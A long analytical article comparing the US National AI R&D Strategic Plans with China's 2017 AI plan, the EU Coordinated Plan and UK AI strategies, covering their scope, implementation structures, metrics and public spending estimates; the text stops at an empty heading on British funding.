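# The US National AI R&amp;D Strategic Plans Compared with the AI Strategies of China, the EU and the UK

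## The US plans and the strategies they are compared with

A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets out what artificial intelligence research it will fund, which industries it hopes to build up, how it will train people and what rules it will make. Dozens of governments have published one since 2016. Scholars and think tanks compare these documents to find out how the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom differ in their approach to AI. For the United States, they often use the National AI Research and Development (R&D) Strategic Plan, which the federal government issued in 2016 and revised in 2019 and 2023.

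The US plans are narrower than the documents scholars compare them with. They set priorities for federally funded research, while China's 2017 plan, the EU's Coordinated Plan and the UK strategies also cover industry, skills and regulation. This difference in scope affects almost every comparison.

### The three US plans

All three plans come from the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) leads the work.

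On 3 May 2016 the Obama administration announced a new NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI. On 15 June the subcommittee directed NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research across agencies, to write a plan, and NITRD formed a task force to do so. The NSTC published this first plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research And Development Strategic Plan*, in October. It sets objectives for federally funded AI research, both inside government and in universities, with particular attention to areas "that industry is unlikely to address". Its two recommendations are to develop a framework for coordinating the agencies' investments and to study how to sustain a healthy AI research workforce.

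The first Trump administration issued an update in June 2019 through the National Science and Technology Council's Select Committee on AI. It kept the seven strategies of the 2016 plan and added an eighth. Under President Biden, the same committee produced the third edition, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, which came out in May 2023 and added a ninth.

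| No. | Subject of the strategy | In the plan since |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long-term investment in AI research | 2016 |
| 2 | Methods for collaboration between humans and AI | 2016 |
| 3 | Ethical, legal and societal implications | 2016 |
| 4 | Safety and security of AI systems | 2016 |
| 5 | Shared public datasets and environments for training and testing | 2016 |
| 6 | Measurement through standards and benchmarks | 2016 |
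| 7 | Needs of the AI research workforce | 2016 |
| 8 | Public-private partnerships | 2019 |
| 9 | International collaboration in AI research | 2023 |

The 2023 edition revises the earlier plans. Its drafters kept the text from 2016 and 2019 that they considered relevant, and they judged the 2019 strategies broadly valid. The headings changed little. Strategy 1 now covers investment in "fundamental and responsible AI research" instead of "AI research", and Strategy 6 refers to AI "systems" where the 2016 plan had "technologies". The text under the headings changed more. The drafters added the risks of generative AI to Strategy 1 and tied Strategy 6 to two documents from the Biden years, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. Because the 2023 edition retains earlier text, a sentence quoted from it as evidence of Biden's policy may date from 2016.

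The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives a more political account of this history. ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025) describe a plan that began under Obama, was updated under Trump and expanded under Biden, and always reflected the priorities of the administration in office. That account seems too neat to me, because the plan's framework survived two changes of party, but it fits the shifts of emphasis well enough.

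### The successor plan

In April 2025 the second Trump administration set out to replace the 2023 edition. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), which NITRD's coordination office submitted on OSTP's behalf, gave the public until 29 May to suggest how the government could rewrite the "previous administration's" plan. The new version was meant to look three to five years ahead and help maintain American dominance in AI. It would still focus particularly on areas that industry is unlikely to address, a phrase repeated word for word from 2016.

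NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), posted on 11 June, contains 332 replies. A parallel request about a broader policy document, the AI Action Plan, had drawn 10,068. ITIF argued in its reply that the 2023 strategic plan focused too much on reducing risk, and that the next one should make "unlocking" AI the guiding goal of federal research.

The White House released the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a recap by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that the plan is 23 pages long and that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, was one of its three authors. The Action Plan recommends that OSTP lead the publication of a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan to guide federal research investment. In the text reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies,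 this recommendation appears, rather oddly, in a passage on open-source models. Two later passages call the R&D plan "forthcoming" and say it should cover research into new paradigms for AI and work on making AI systems easier to interpret, control and protect against attack.

More than a year later there is no sign of the R&D plan. In January 2026 the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing with Kratsios, still described the plan as a recommendation and cited only the request of April 2025 as a step towards it. In June 2026 the public comments were still the newest item on NITRD's list of publications.

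The memorandum that OSTP and the White House budget office sent to all agencies on 21 July 2026 is stronger evidence, because it does part of an R&D plan's job. In *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and Vought (2026) instruct agencies on which research to favour in their budgets for fiscal year 2028. Its fourteen pages never mention a National AI R&D Strategic Plan, existing or forthcoming. For AI, they direct agencies to the Genesis Mission, a November 2025 programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. As in the R&D plans, the reasoning is that public money should not crowd into fields where private capital is already abundant. But the memorandum could replace a new plan only in part, because the Genesis Mission is mostly about using AI to do science, whereas the R&D plans are largely about research on AI itself.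 The memorandum also has nothing on the ethics, safety or evaluation of AI systems, to which the 2023 edition gives three of its nine strategies.

The 2023 edition of the R&D plan appears to be the latest as of December 2026. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) covers all 103 of the Action Plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It finds a completed public output for seven, partial implementation for 54, work in progress on nine, and no publicly verifiable result for 33. Its discussion does not name the R&D plan, so it does not settle whether there is a newer edition. In October 2026 the administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, featured the Action Plan and a series of executive orders most prominently. OSTP may have released a newer edition quietly in the autumn, but nothing suggests that it did.

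The National AI R&D Strategic Plan is separate from the AI strategy that OSTP promised in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026), along with strategies for other technologies. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, a news story for The Next Web, Stan (2026) wrote that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan, which readers could easily mistake for the R&D plan. Stan meant the promised strategy, and was waiting to see whether it would count open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) as a critical technology. The August document, required by the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, covers science relevant to military capability and homeland defence, and an AI strategy under it would serve those ends. The R&D plan is broader, and the team that wrote the 2023 edition included officials from the departments of agriculture,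 transport and veterans' affairs.

### The Chinese, European and British documents

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan sets goals for three dates. The last goal is for China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Besides research, the plan covers the growth of an AI industry, the use of AI in government and cities, education, law and ethics, and cooperation between civilian and military developers.

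The EU Coordinated Plan dates from December 2018. The European Commission drew it up with the member states. It is best understood as an agreement among governments about what each will do, since the member states hold much of the money and most of the authority over education and research. The Commission encouraged every member state to adopt a national strategy by mid-2019. The plan covers research, investment, data, skills, the public sector and ethical guidelines. The Commission revised it in April 2021, when it also proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on AI.

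Two UK documents appear in comparisons. The AI Sector Deal of April 2018 was an agreement between the government and the AI industry under the 2017 Industrial Strategy. It included commitments from companies and universities as well as the government. None of the US plans commits companies to anything. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 is a government paper that the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport presented to Parliament. Its ten-year plan covers investment in the country's AI capacity, the spread of AI across sectors and regions, and regulation.

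### Which document stands for a country

CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, surveyed national and regional AI strategies in 2018 and concluded that the United States had no overarching strategy, although the 2016 plan was by then two years old. This judgement is defensible given the plan's scope, since a plan for federal research need not amount to a strategy for the country. Radu's study of twelve national strategies published between April 2016 and February 2019 did include the United States, according to the literature review in *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024).

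Tjondronegoro's own study treats the R&D plan as the American national strategy. It combines five rankings of countries, by measures such as research output and business adoption, and places the United States first, China second and the United Kingdom third. It then compares one strategy document from each of fourteen countries, using the 50-page R&D plan of June 2019 for the United States. The study describes its documents as the latest, but the 2023 edition of the R&D plan had been out for some time when the study appeared. The table of documents also has two smaller errors. It dates the Chinese plan to June 2017 and places the plan's issuers in the "Republic of China", the official name of Taiwan.

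A larger difficulty is that the documents are so different in kind. Tjondronegoro includes the American research agenda and the Chinese cabinet plan alongside a report that a French prime minister commissioned from Cédric Villani and, for Canada, a paper by the Information and Communications Technology Council, which is not a government department. Similar headings in these documents may therefore cover different things. Strategy 7 of the 2016 US plan, for example, proposes a better understanding of how many AI researchers the country will need. The 2023 edition adds the retraining of workers and teaching at all levels, but still mainly as subjects for research. A reader checking the documents for "skills" would nevertheless tick Strategy 7, along with the Chinese and British chapters on education.

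Gaps in these documents mislead in the same way. Readers can infer a country's attitude from an omission only if they know that the subject belonged in the document. A plan for research funding will contain no rules for companies, whatever the government thinks about regulation. President Biden's main measure on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, was separate from the R&D plan, so a scholar who read only the plan might conclude that his administration had no interest in governing industry.

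*How countries write their AI futures*, an LSE Business Review article by Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers, founders of the policy database x.Machina, compares the most recent flagship AI strategies of 56 countries. Antoine and Chalmers scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They used the scores to measure how each text balances the language of ethics and regulation against that of growth and innovation, and how much it stresses practical delivery. They then clustered the full profiles into four groups. They report that the United States falls into a growth-oriented group with Britain, Italy, Sweden, Brazil and Bangladesh, among others, while China shares a group with India and Japan. They conclude that the familiar division into American, European and Chinese models is a poor guide to what strategies emphasise.

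For the United States, the study used the AI Action Plan of 2025. It adds that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026, which are shorter and more targeted, would put the country elsewhere on the map. The study does not score the R&D plan. The 2023 edition devotes one strategy to ethics and another to safety, so it would probably move the United States towards the ethics-and-regulation end, but this is a guess until someone scores the plan.

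Antoine and Chalmers regard this instability as part of their point, since governments write each text for a particular purpose at a particular moment. That is reasonable, but the instability also weakens their main finding. If the American position depends on the document chosen, the Chinese, Indian and Japanese positions may too, and they group those three countries on the basis of one text each. The American group's full label, "Growth-oriented (Climate + Data)", may suit the group as a whole but describes the American text poorly, since the Action Plan's best-known reference to climate change is an instruction to delete the subject from a federal framework on AI risk.

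No single US document matches China's 2017 plan in both date and scope. The R&D plans of 2016 and 2019 are close in date but cover only research. The AI Action Plan is comparably broad but came eight years later, from a different administration and after the arrival of generative AI. A sound comparison of research priorities sets the US plans against the research chapters of the Chinese, European and British documents. A comparison of industry, skills or regulation needs other American sources, such as executive orders and statutes, and should name them.

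## How each plan gives government its tasks

The American research plans leave most decisions to agencies with their own missions and budgets. China's 2017 plan has the authority of the cabinet and includes dates and monetary figures, but it also depends on decisions by others, including companies that were working on AI before the plan existed.

### From the White House to the agencies

The R&D plans give federal agencies very few orders. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's deputy assistant for technology policy, wrote in his cover letter to the 2019 edition of *The National Artificial Intelligence Research And Development Strategic Plan* that it "does not define specific research agendas for Federal agency investments" and instead sets an expectation for the portfolio as a whole. Under a similar letter in the 2016 edition, agencies would keep to priorities that suited their own missions,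 legal powers and budgets while coordinating with one another. The Department of Energy could agree with the plan and still fund much the same research as before.

Some of the wording in the US plans is even looser. The 2019 plan says that "detailed roadmaps should be developed" to put it into practice, but does not say who should write them or by when. Much of the 2023 plan lists research that "is needed". Where it addresses agencies directly, it often asks them only to "consider" something, such as international fellowships for AI researchers.

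Agencies get firmer instructions from outside the plan. Executive Order 13859, signed by President Trump in February 2019, directed agencies to give AI research priority in their annual budgets, and the plan issued that June listed the areas to favour. OSTP and the White House budget office also send agencies a memorandum on research priorities each year, such as the one dated July 2026. Agencies have more reason to heed the memorandum than the plan, because the budget office later reviews their funding requests.

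Three interagency bodies link the plan to the agencies, though none of them controls an agency's budget. The Select Committee on AI consists of the heads of the main research departments and advises the White House on priorities. The agencies' AI leaders sit on a subcommittee below it, which carries out the Select Committee's assignments and maintains the plan. Research programme managers and technical experts meet in NITRD's AI R&D working group, which coordinates their programmes and reports what the government spends.

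Congress wrote this arrangement into law with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021. The Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), requires an interagency committee to write a strategic plan for AI within two years, with goals, priorities and metrics, and to update it at least every three years. The committee must also propose a coordinated AI budget each year and report spending to fifteen committees of Congress. The White House made the existing Select Committee permanent and gave it this job. A separate advisory committee, with members from universities, companies and civil society, reviews progress against the plan's metrics. The initiative ends after ten years unless Congress extends it.

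The Act requires the committee to produce a plan but does not require agencies to follow it. The two-year deadline fell at the start of 2023, but the new edition did not appear until that May. Counting three years from then, the next update was due in May 2026. No successor was in sight by December, so the government appears to be about half a year late. The section of the Act that requires the plan sets no penalty. The administration could argue that the AI Action Plan counts as the update, but that would be hard to reconcile with the Action Plan's own call for a new R&D plan.

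The 2023 edition lists its metrics on a single page at the end. The National Science and Technology Council proposes to track spending on AI research and education, scholarships and fellowships, programmes shared by several agencies, and federally supported test facilities. It would also count the users and datasets of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. These metrics mostly measure effort, and none would show whether anyone had solved the research problems described in the preceding 37 pages. None has a target value or deals specifically with ethics, safety or international collaboration.

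The agencies are supposed to report on these metrics every three years, so they largely assess their own performance. NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress Report* stresses the growth in federal investment since the previous report. It covers five years and its predecessor covered four, so reporting has not yet followed the three-year schedule.

### From the State Council to ministries, cities and firms

China's 2017 plan, which the State Council issued as a formal notice, reads much more like an order. Its last chapter, translated by a group of specialists on Chinese technology policy in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), puts a "leading small group" in overall charge. This is a body of senior officials that coordinates policy across ministries. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs the major research projects and houses an office to implement the plan, and a committee of experts advises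 on strategy. Officials must break the plan into tasks, assign each one a responsible unit and a schedule, and assess progress every year and at an interim stage.

The plan does not break down its tasks itself. It gives specific jobs to few bodies other than the science ministry, and much of the last chapter amounts to an instruction to assign the work.

New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) describes an implementation office in which 15 other agencies joined China's science ministry. By the end of 2017, the industry ministry had issued a three-year action plan and Shanghai had its own implementing measures. Several other large cities, including Beijing, Tianjin and Wuhan, also produced AI plans. The science ministry was nominally in the lead, but its authority overlapped with that of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's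 economic planning agency, which had wide discretion to give subsidies and launched an alliance of more than 200 companies.

The staged targets are the best-known part of the plan:

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | Intended position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB | In step with advanced countries |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB | World-leading in some technologies and applications |
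| 2030 | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB | The world's primary AI innovation centre |

These figures describe what companies should produce, so no ministry can meet them by its own efforts. The first target required by far the fastest growth. A month after the plan came out, Laskai put the industry's size at about 10 billion RMB in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. Reaching 150 billion by the end of 2020 from that base meant more than doubling every year, while the later targets imply growth of only 20 to 22 per cent a year. The plan does not define the "core" industry, however, so officials could meet the targets by counting more businesses as part of it.

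The state used its authority more directly in November 2017, when it named four firms as the first AI "national team". It gave each a field in which to build an open innovation platform, a set of tools that other companies could use for their own products. Baidu got self-driving vehicles, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek voice recognition. The 2017 plan itself names no companies, although ChinAI Archive's online overview, *The Plan*, attributes these assignments to it. All four firms were already working in their fields when they were chosen. Triolo and Goodrich observe in their New America essay that none of the initiatives was new and that officials seemed keen to take credit for them.

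### Member states in the EU, a central office in Britain

The European Commission cannot instruct member states as the State Council instructs provinces, so the Coordinated Plan depends on them to act. Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, note that the 2021 revision encourages member states to monitor and evaluate their AI policies regularly. The Commission also follows developments through its AI Watch service. The encouragement seems to have had limited effect, since they report that only Finland, France and Hungary had set performance indicators for the results of their policies.

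Britain passes tasks through fewer layers of government. A central unit, the Office for AI, oversaw the 2021 strategy. The strategy sorts its actions into short, medium and long term and leaves the choice of indicators for later. The 2018 Sector Deal relied on an exchange of commitments between government and industry. Such a deal gives a government partners with an interest in the outcome, but little power over a company that changes its mind.

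### State-led China and market-led America

Many comparisons reduce these differences to a contrast between a Chinese state that leads and an American state that leaves AI to the market. Papyshev and Yarime (2023) gave this contrast a systematic form. They coded the functions that 31 national strategies assign to the state, found thirteen, and grouped them into three roles:

- Development covers R&D, public-sector applications, digital infrastructure and national challenges.
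- Control covers ethics, regulation, data and national security.
- Promotion covers human capital, support for the private sector, public awareness, international cooperation and financial support.

Papyshev and Yarime then ran a statistical model that sorts words into topics by how often they occur together, and averaged its results with their own coding. For Lithuania, Promotion made up 40 per cent of the strategy in their coding and 35 per cent in the model, so its final score was 37.5 per cent, the highest of the country's three. They classed China, Japan, South Korea and Russia under Development, most of the EU countries under Control, and the United States and the United Kingdom under Promotion. They interpret Development as a state that chooses a direction and brings others along, and Promotion as a more hands-off arrangement in which companies lead.

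The interpretation goes further than the method allows, because the scores measure which subjects a text covers, which is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. Research counts towards Development whether a ministry picks the projects or scientists propose them. Financial support counts towards Promotion, although paying for a technology can be one of the more forceful kinds of state intervention. The supposedly hands-off group also includes Saudi Arabia and Singapore, whose governments few people would call hands-off.

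China's plan doesn't fit the contrast well, because it contains support for either view of China within a page. Under "Market-Dominant", one of the plan's four basic principles, companies choose which technologies to pursue and take the main role in setting commercial product standards, while the government provides planning, policy support, security, market regulation and ethical rules. The chapter on resources also gives the market the dominant role in allocating them. But another of the four principles praises the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings.

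The plan's translators disagreed about how to read it. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers traces the document to the habits of central planning and compares it to a list for Santa, with little on how to reach its goals except by spending money. He suspects that some phrases are there to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy, though he expects considerable resources to follow. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster doubt that officials will lead AI development in substance, because private companies have the data and can pay for the best people. They think a science ministry with waning influence is using AI to stay relevant. Elsa Kania takes the plan most seriously, as a detailed agenda with significant funding that might help China overtake the United States. These readings can be compatible, because a ministry may write a plan partly to protect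 its own position and still direct a great deal of money.

The evidence on timing favours Triolo and Webster. Laskai points out that before the plan appeared, ministries, provinces and cities such as Shanghai and Tianjin had AI policies, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were already investing heavily. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) says the companies' efforts came before the recent policy support. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* disputes the picture of a single actor directed from the top and describes many actors pursuing their own interests. Triolo and Goodrich thought it very likely that Chinese companies together spent more on AI research than their government did, although the government published no total against which to check this.

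Companies that moved before the plan were not necessarily free of state influence. Chinese local officials are promoted partly on economic performance, so when Beijing signals what counts as success, cities compete to deliver it. This competition produces experiments that the central government can copy, but also coordination problems. Laskai reads the plan mainly as a signal of this kind. The large internet firms also responded to it, showing deference while continuing their existing projects. The fact that they moved first does not show what they would have done after 2017 without the plan.

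The US and Chinese governments also gave similar reasons for their roles. Triolo and Goodrich found that Chinese officials aimed their early efforts at basic theory and AI chips, where the country's companies were weak. As in the American plans, the government takes on work that companies leave undone, although the Chinese government also takes on much more.

### Targets and indicators

Pelissari and colleagues took 56 indicators that a Brazilian research centre had proposed for tracking AI, looked for them in the strategies of twelve other countries, and grouped the countries by how far they relied on indicators. They mistakenly put both China and the United States in the bottom group, with Australia and Chile, as countries whose strategies neither use indicators nor plan to.

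Neither placement is justified. The study says that the Chinese plan mentions no quantitative metrics, but the plan contains six output figures with dates. Although these are targets rather than indicators, they include the size of the core AI industry, which is closely related to an indicator the study itself lists as useful, revenue from AI products and services. The plan can fairly be criticized for promising annual assessments without saying what the assessors should measure.

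For the United States, Pelissari and colleagues used the 2016 plan, an annual report from 2020 and the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, an independent advisory body. They left out the 2023 edition of the R&D plan, which was about two years old by then. The closing page of that edition proposes the kind of measures they were looking for, such as investment in AI research and the number of fellowships.

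With these corrections, the two countries look more like opposites. China set numerical targets for its industry but did not say how to judge each ministry's contribution, so a ministry can share the credit for growth it did little to cause. The United States chose metrics for its agencies' work but set no targets, so an agency cannot fail by these metrics.

### The plans of 2025 and 2026

The July 2025 AI Action Plan is closer in form to a Chinese plan than any of the R&D plans are. It covers industry, infrastructure and foreign policy, and many of its recommendations name a lead department. But it sets few deadlines, and the tally of its progress came from a think tank, the Wilson Center.

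The Action Plan calls for private companies to lead and the government to remove obstacles, but some of its recommendations give the government an active part in the market. The Commerce Department is to gather proposals from groups of companies for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. Agencies that fund AI projects are to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding money. The government goes further in the Genesis Mission, where it runs the programme itself.

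China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan sets targets for the use of AI, whereas the 2017 targets were for the size of the industry. AI-enabled devices and software agents should reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The National Development and Reform Commission coordinates it, which moves the main responsibility from the science ministry to the economic planners. The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 includes AI Plus in its general economic programme, continuing a shift that began when the previous Five-Year Plan absorbed much of AI policy.

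China's government sets a target rate of AI adoption for the whole economy and expects provinces and cities to help reach it. The US government sets no such target and has no comparable power over the fifty states, so the Action Plan uses federal funding to influence them. The old contrast between a "state-led" China and a "market-led" United States still holds in this one respect. As a description of who develops the technology, it was doubtful in 2017 and is more doubtful now. Companies build the leading systems in both countries, and both governments want the rest of the economy to use them as soon as possible.

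## How public money is promised and counted

The US R&D plans set priorities but provide no funding. Congress decides each year what agencies may spend. OSTP has almost no money of its own to distribute. The administration requested just under $8 million for the office for 2027, according to the House Science Committee (2026). CIFAR's 2018 survey separated funded strategies from guiding ones, and by that distinction the US plans are guiding ones. The large sums in China's 2017 plan are output targets for industry, not public spending.

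Comparing the two governments' spending therefore requires other sources, and their figures measure different things. An announcement states an intention, often for many years ahead. A budget request is the amount a president asks Congress for. An investment target may include money that companies are supposed to provide. An outlay is money a government has spent.

In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) graded expenditures as actual, estimated, budgeted or aspirational. An actual expenditure is money already spent, while an aspirational one is an announcement whose timing or source makes it doubtful. NITRD uses "actual" differently in its official tables. Its "actual" figures for 2024 are budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money that agencies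 may pay out later.

### An estimate for China in 2018

China's finance ministry publishes what the government spends on research, but not how much of it goes to AI. Acharya and Arnold (2019) tried to estimate that amount in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a study for CSET. They worked out AI's share of two programmes that publish details of their projects, then applied those shares to the whole research budget.

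The estimate for basic research is based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. A keyword search found 1,268 AI-related grants, worth 3.1 per cent of the grant money. In the foundation's own figures for its main programme, AI's share was 1.2 per cent, or 3.2 per cent with automation included.

For applied research and development, Acharya and Arnold examined 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programs, containing 594 sub-projects. They first counted only sub-projects that explicitly mentioned AI, intelligent systems or an AI method, and found 22, which accounted for about 3 per cent of the funds. When they also included robotics and "smart" systems, the count rose to 85 and the share to 13 per cent. They lowered this upper figure to 10 per cent, partly because many of the extra projects would spend heavily on hardware.

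| Civilian R&D, 2018 | Total | AI share | AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 billion RMB | 1–3% | 0.65–2 billion RMB |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 billion RMB | 3–10% | 11–37 billion RMB |
| Both | 436.7 billion RMB | | 11.7–39 billion RMB ($1.7–5.7 billion) |

Nearly all of the result comes from the second row, where the evidence is weak. The calls for proposals covered 13.6 billion RMB, and the estimate extrapolates from them to a budget 27 times as large. Most of the calls were also published after the year they are supposed to represent.

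The defence estimate is even rougher. The finance ministry left 308.8 billion RMB of science spending unexplained. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, though they thought this highly unlikely. They also assumed that 60 per cent of it went to R&D and that 1 to 10 per cent of that R&D money went to AI. This gives 1.8 to 19 billion RMB, or up to $2.7 billion. Adding the civilian range brings the total to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion, an estimate in which they have "very low certainty".

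The study presents these numbers only as an order-of-magnitude estimate and warns against citing the component figures on their own. The civilian range is one of those components, so quoting $5.7 billion as China's civilian spending misuses the study. The study concludes, with low to moderate confidence, that the Chinese government probably spent a few billion dollars on AI R&D in 2018.

They are more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year. This is the more useful finding because claims that it was were common at the time. In July 2018 a US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, estimated China's total spending on AI systems at $12 billion in 2017 and expected at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not say that this was R&D, or even public money, but commentators compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

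### The count under the American definition

NITRD sorts federal computing research into categories and puts a project under AI only if it does not mainly belong in another category. A robotics project usually goes under robotics, even if the robot depends on machine learning. Colvin and colleagues applied this rule to four Chinese funding mechanisms. They counted money as comparable only if it also came from the central government, paid for R&D and was likely to materialise.

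They found $138 million for 2018: $32 million from the science foundation, $24 million from the key programmes and $82 million from a set of "megaprojects" in priority technologies. Only the science foundation figure met their standard for a credible comparison, and they considered the other two partly comparable. They examined about 50 per cent more key programme money than Acharya and Arnold had, but classed only 0.7 per cent of it as AI.

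The $138 million is a lower bound for the mechanisms that Colvin and colleagues could examine. The science foundation and the key programmes account for only about a tenth of China's $60 billion of non-defence R&D, and the rest is less transparent. They conclude that nobody can calculate a credible national total from public data.

The choice of definition alone can reverse the ranking of the two countries. For fiscal year 2020, NITRD reported $654.4 million of non-defence research in the AI category and another $319.1 million of AI work in other categories.

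| Way of counting | China, 2018 | United States, fiscal 2020 | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: Acharya and Arnold's civilian range, against all US AI work | $1.7–5.7 billion | $974 million | China, by 1.7 to 5.9 times |
| Narrow: Colvin and colleagues' comparable spending, against the US AI category | $138 million | $654 million | United States, by 4.7 times |
| Narrow shares applied to China's whole civilian R&D budget | About $480 million | $654 million | United States, by 1.4 times |

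The first two ratios are not reliable comparisons of Chinese and American funding. The broad count includes funding from Chinese local governments but not from American states, and the narrow one leaves out most of China's research budget. Both also compare Chinese funding from 2018 with an American budget request for a later year.

The third row multiplies the budget in Acharya and Arnold's study by the shares that Colvin and colleagues found, roughly 1 per cent for basic research and 0.7 per cent for the rest. Colvin and colleagues warn against this kind of extrapolation, and the result should not be read as an estimate of what China spent. But because the budget is the same as in the first row, the comparison isolates the effect of the definition, which is enough to change who leads.

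Adding defence makes US and Chinese spending look more alike. The Pentagon's planned $4 billion would bring the American total for 2020 to about $5 billion, in the middle of the $2.0–8.4 billion range for China. That fits Acharya and Arnold's judgement that China's government "probably isn't dramatically outspending" the US government.

### Guidance funds and Tianjin's $15 billion

The largest Chinese figures usually come from guidance funds. In a typical fund, a central or local government pledges a small amount of capital and invites companies, banks and private investors to supply much more. The fund then buys stakes in businesses. By the end of 2018, China had more than a thousand such funds, with combined targets of over $1.7 trillion. Most served local industry and infrastructure and had no particular connection to high technology.

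Acharya and Arnold show that little of this money may reach AI. They identified 48 funds with a plausible interest in the field and combined fundraising targets of $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of what they announced. At that rate, these 48 would have about $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that in a year, which would be unusually fast, they would have invested $40 billion across all technologies. Even on generous assumptions about AI's share, AI businesses would have received $2–8 billion in 2018. Colvin and colleagues estimated a similar maximum of $6 billion.

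Little of that would be R&D, since a company can spend an investor's money on salespeople or offices. The nearest American equivalent is venture capital. Acharya and Arnold expected a comparison that included this kind of investment on both sides to favour the United States.

Tianjin's announcement of a $15 billion AI fund shows how such figures can mislead. Some writers compared it with what the US federal government had spent on AI research. Colvin and colleagues point out that the $15 billion does not appear to be annual, intended mainly for R&D, provided by the central government or already paid out. CSET quotes Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, comparing a similar figure for Shanghai, "$15 billion over 10 years", with $2 billion over five years from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Shanghai's total is 7.5 times DARPA's, but its annual figure is less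 than four times as large, and the comparison is still between a city's promise and a research agency's programme.

### The EU's €20 billion

The EU's headline figure is a target for public and private AI investment combined. The Commission and member states aimed for €20 billion over 2018–2020, and then €20 billion a year over the following decade. The Commission's own share was €1.5 billion over the first three years and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

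*AI Watch* (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Commission, estimated that the EU invested €12.7–16 billion in AI in 2020. It weighted national statistics on items such as wages, software and research by the share it could attribute to AI. The private sector supplied 67 per cent of the investment. Only 30 per cent, or less than €5 billion, was R&D. The rest included the pay of computing specialists, staff training, equipment, design and branding. Comparing the €20 billion with American federal research spending would therefore repeat the Tianjin mistake.

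Such a broad measure also makes the target easier to reach. Belga News Agency's *EU lags behind leading nations in AI investments* reports that the EU met its goal for 2018–2020, and the yearly estimates from Evas and colleagues add up to at least €30 billion for the period, 50% above the goal.

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, found in its 2024 report that the investment targets were vague and outdated. The Commission had not changed them since 2018 and had no proper system for monitoring how the investments performed. Nobody had settled how much each member state should contribute.

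The EU's auditors and the Commission disagreed about how much the EU had spent on AI. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports the auditors' finding that AI funding for 2021–22 fell €600 million short of the planned €2 billion because the EU's main research programme started late. In its formal reply, the European Commission (2024) put the figure at more than €3 billion, over twice the auditors' amount. The Commission counted money mobilised in calls for proposals and tagged the use of AI in every part of the programme, which probably explains much of the gap.

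The Commission agreed to update its investment targets. But it rejected a common framework for tracking AI funding as too burdensome, and AI-specific performance indicators as unsuited to a fast-moving field. Rejecting the framework is hard to defend, because without common tracking the same dispute can recur every year. The member states' ambassadors, however, largely endorsed the auditors' recommendations that October, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council wants “more investment” in AI*.

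Newer EU promises mix sources of money in the same way. The Commission's package of January 2024 promised around €4 billion by 2027. This included €2.1 billion for supercomputing from the Commission and member states, and about €1 billion of investment that a €100 million EU contribution was meant to attract. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The €200 billion is ten times the old annual target, but it again depends on investment the EU hopes others will make.

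### British sums

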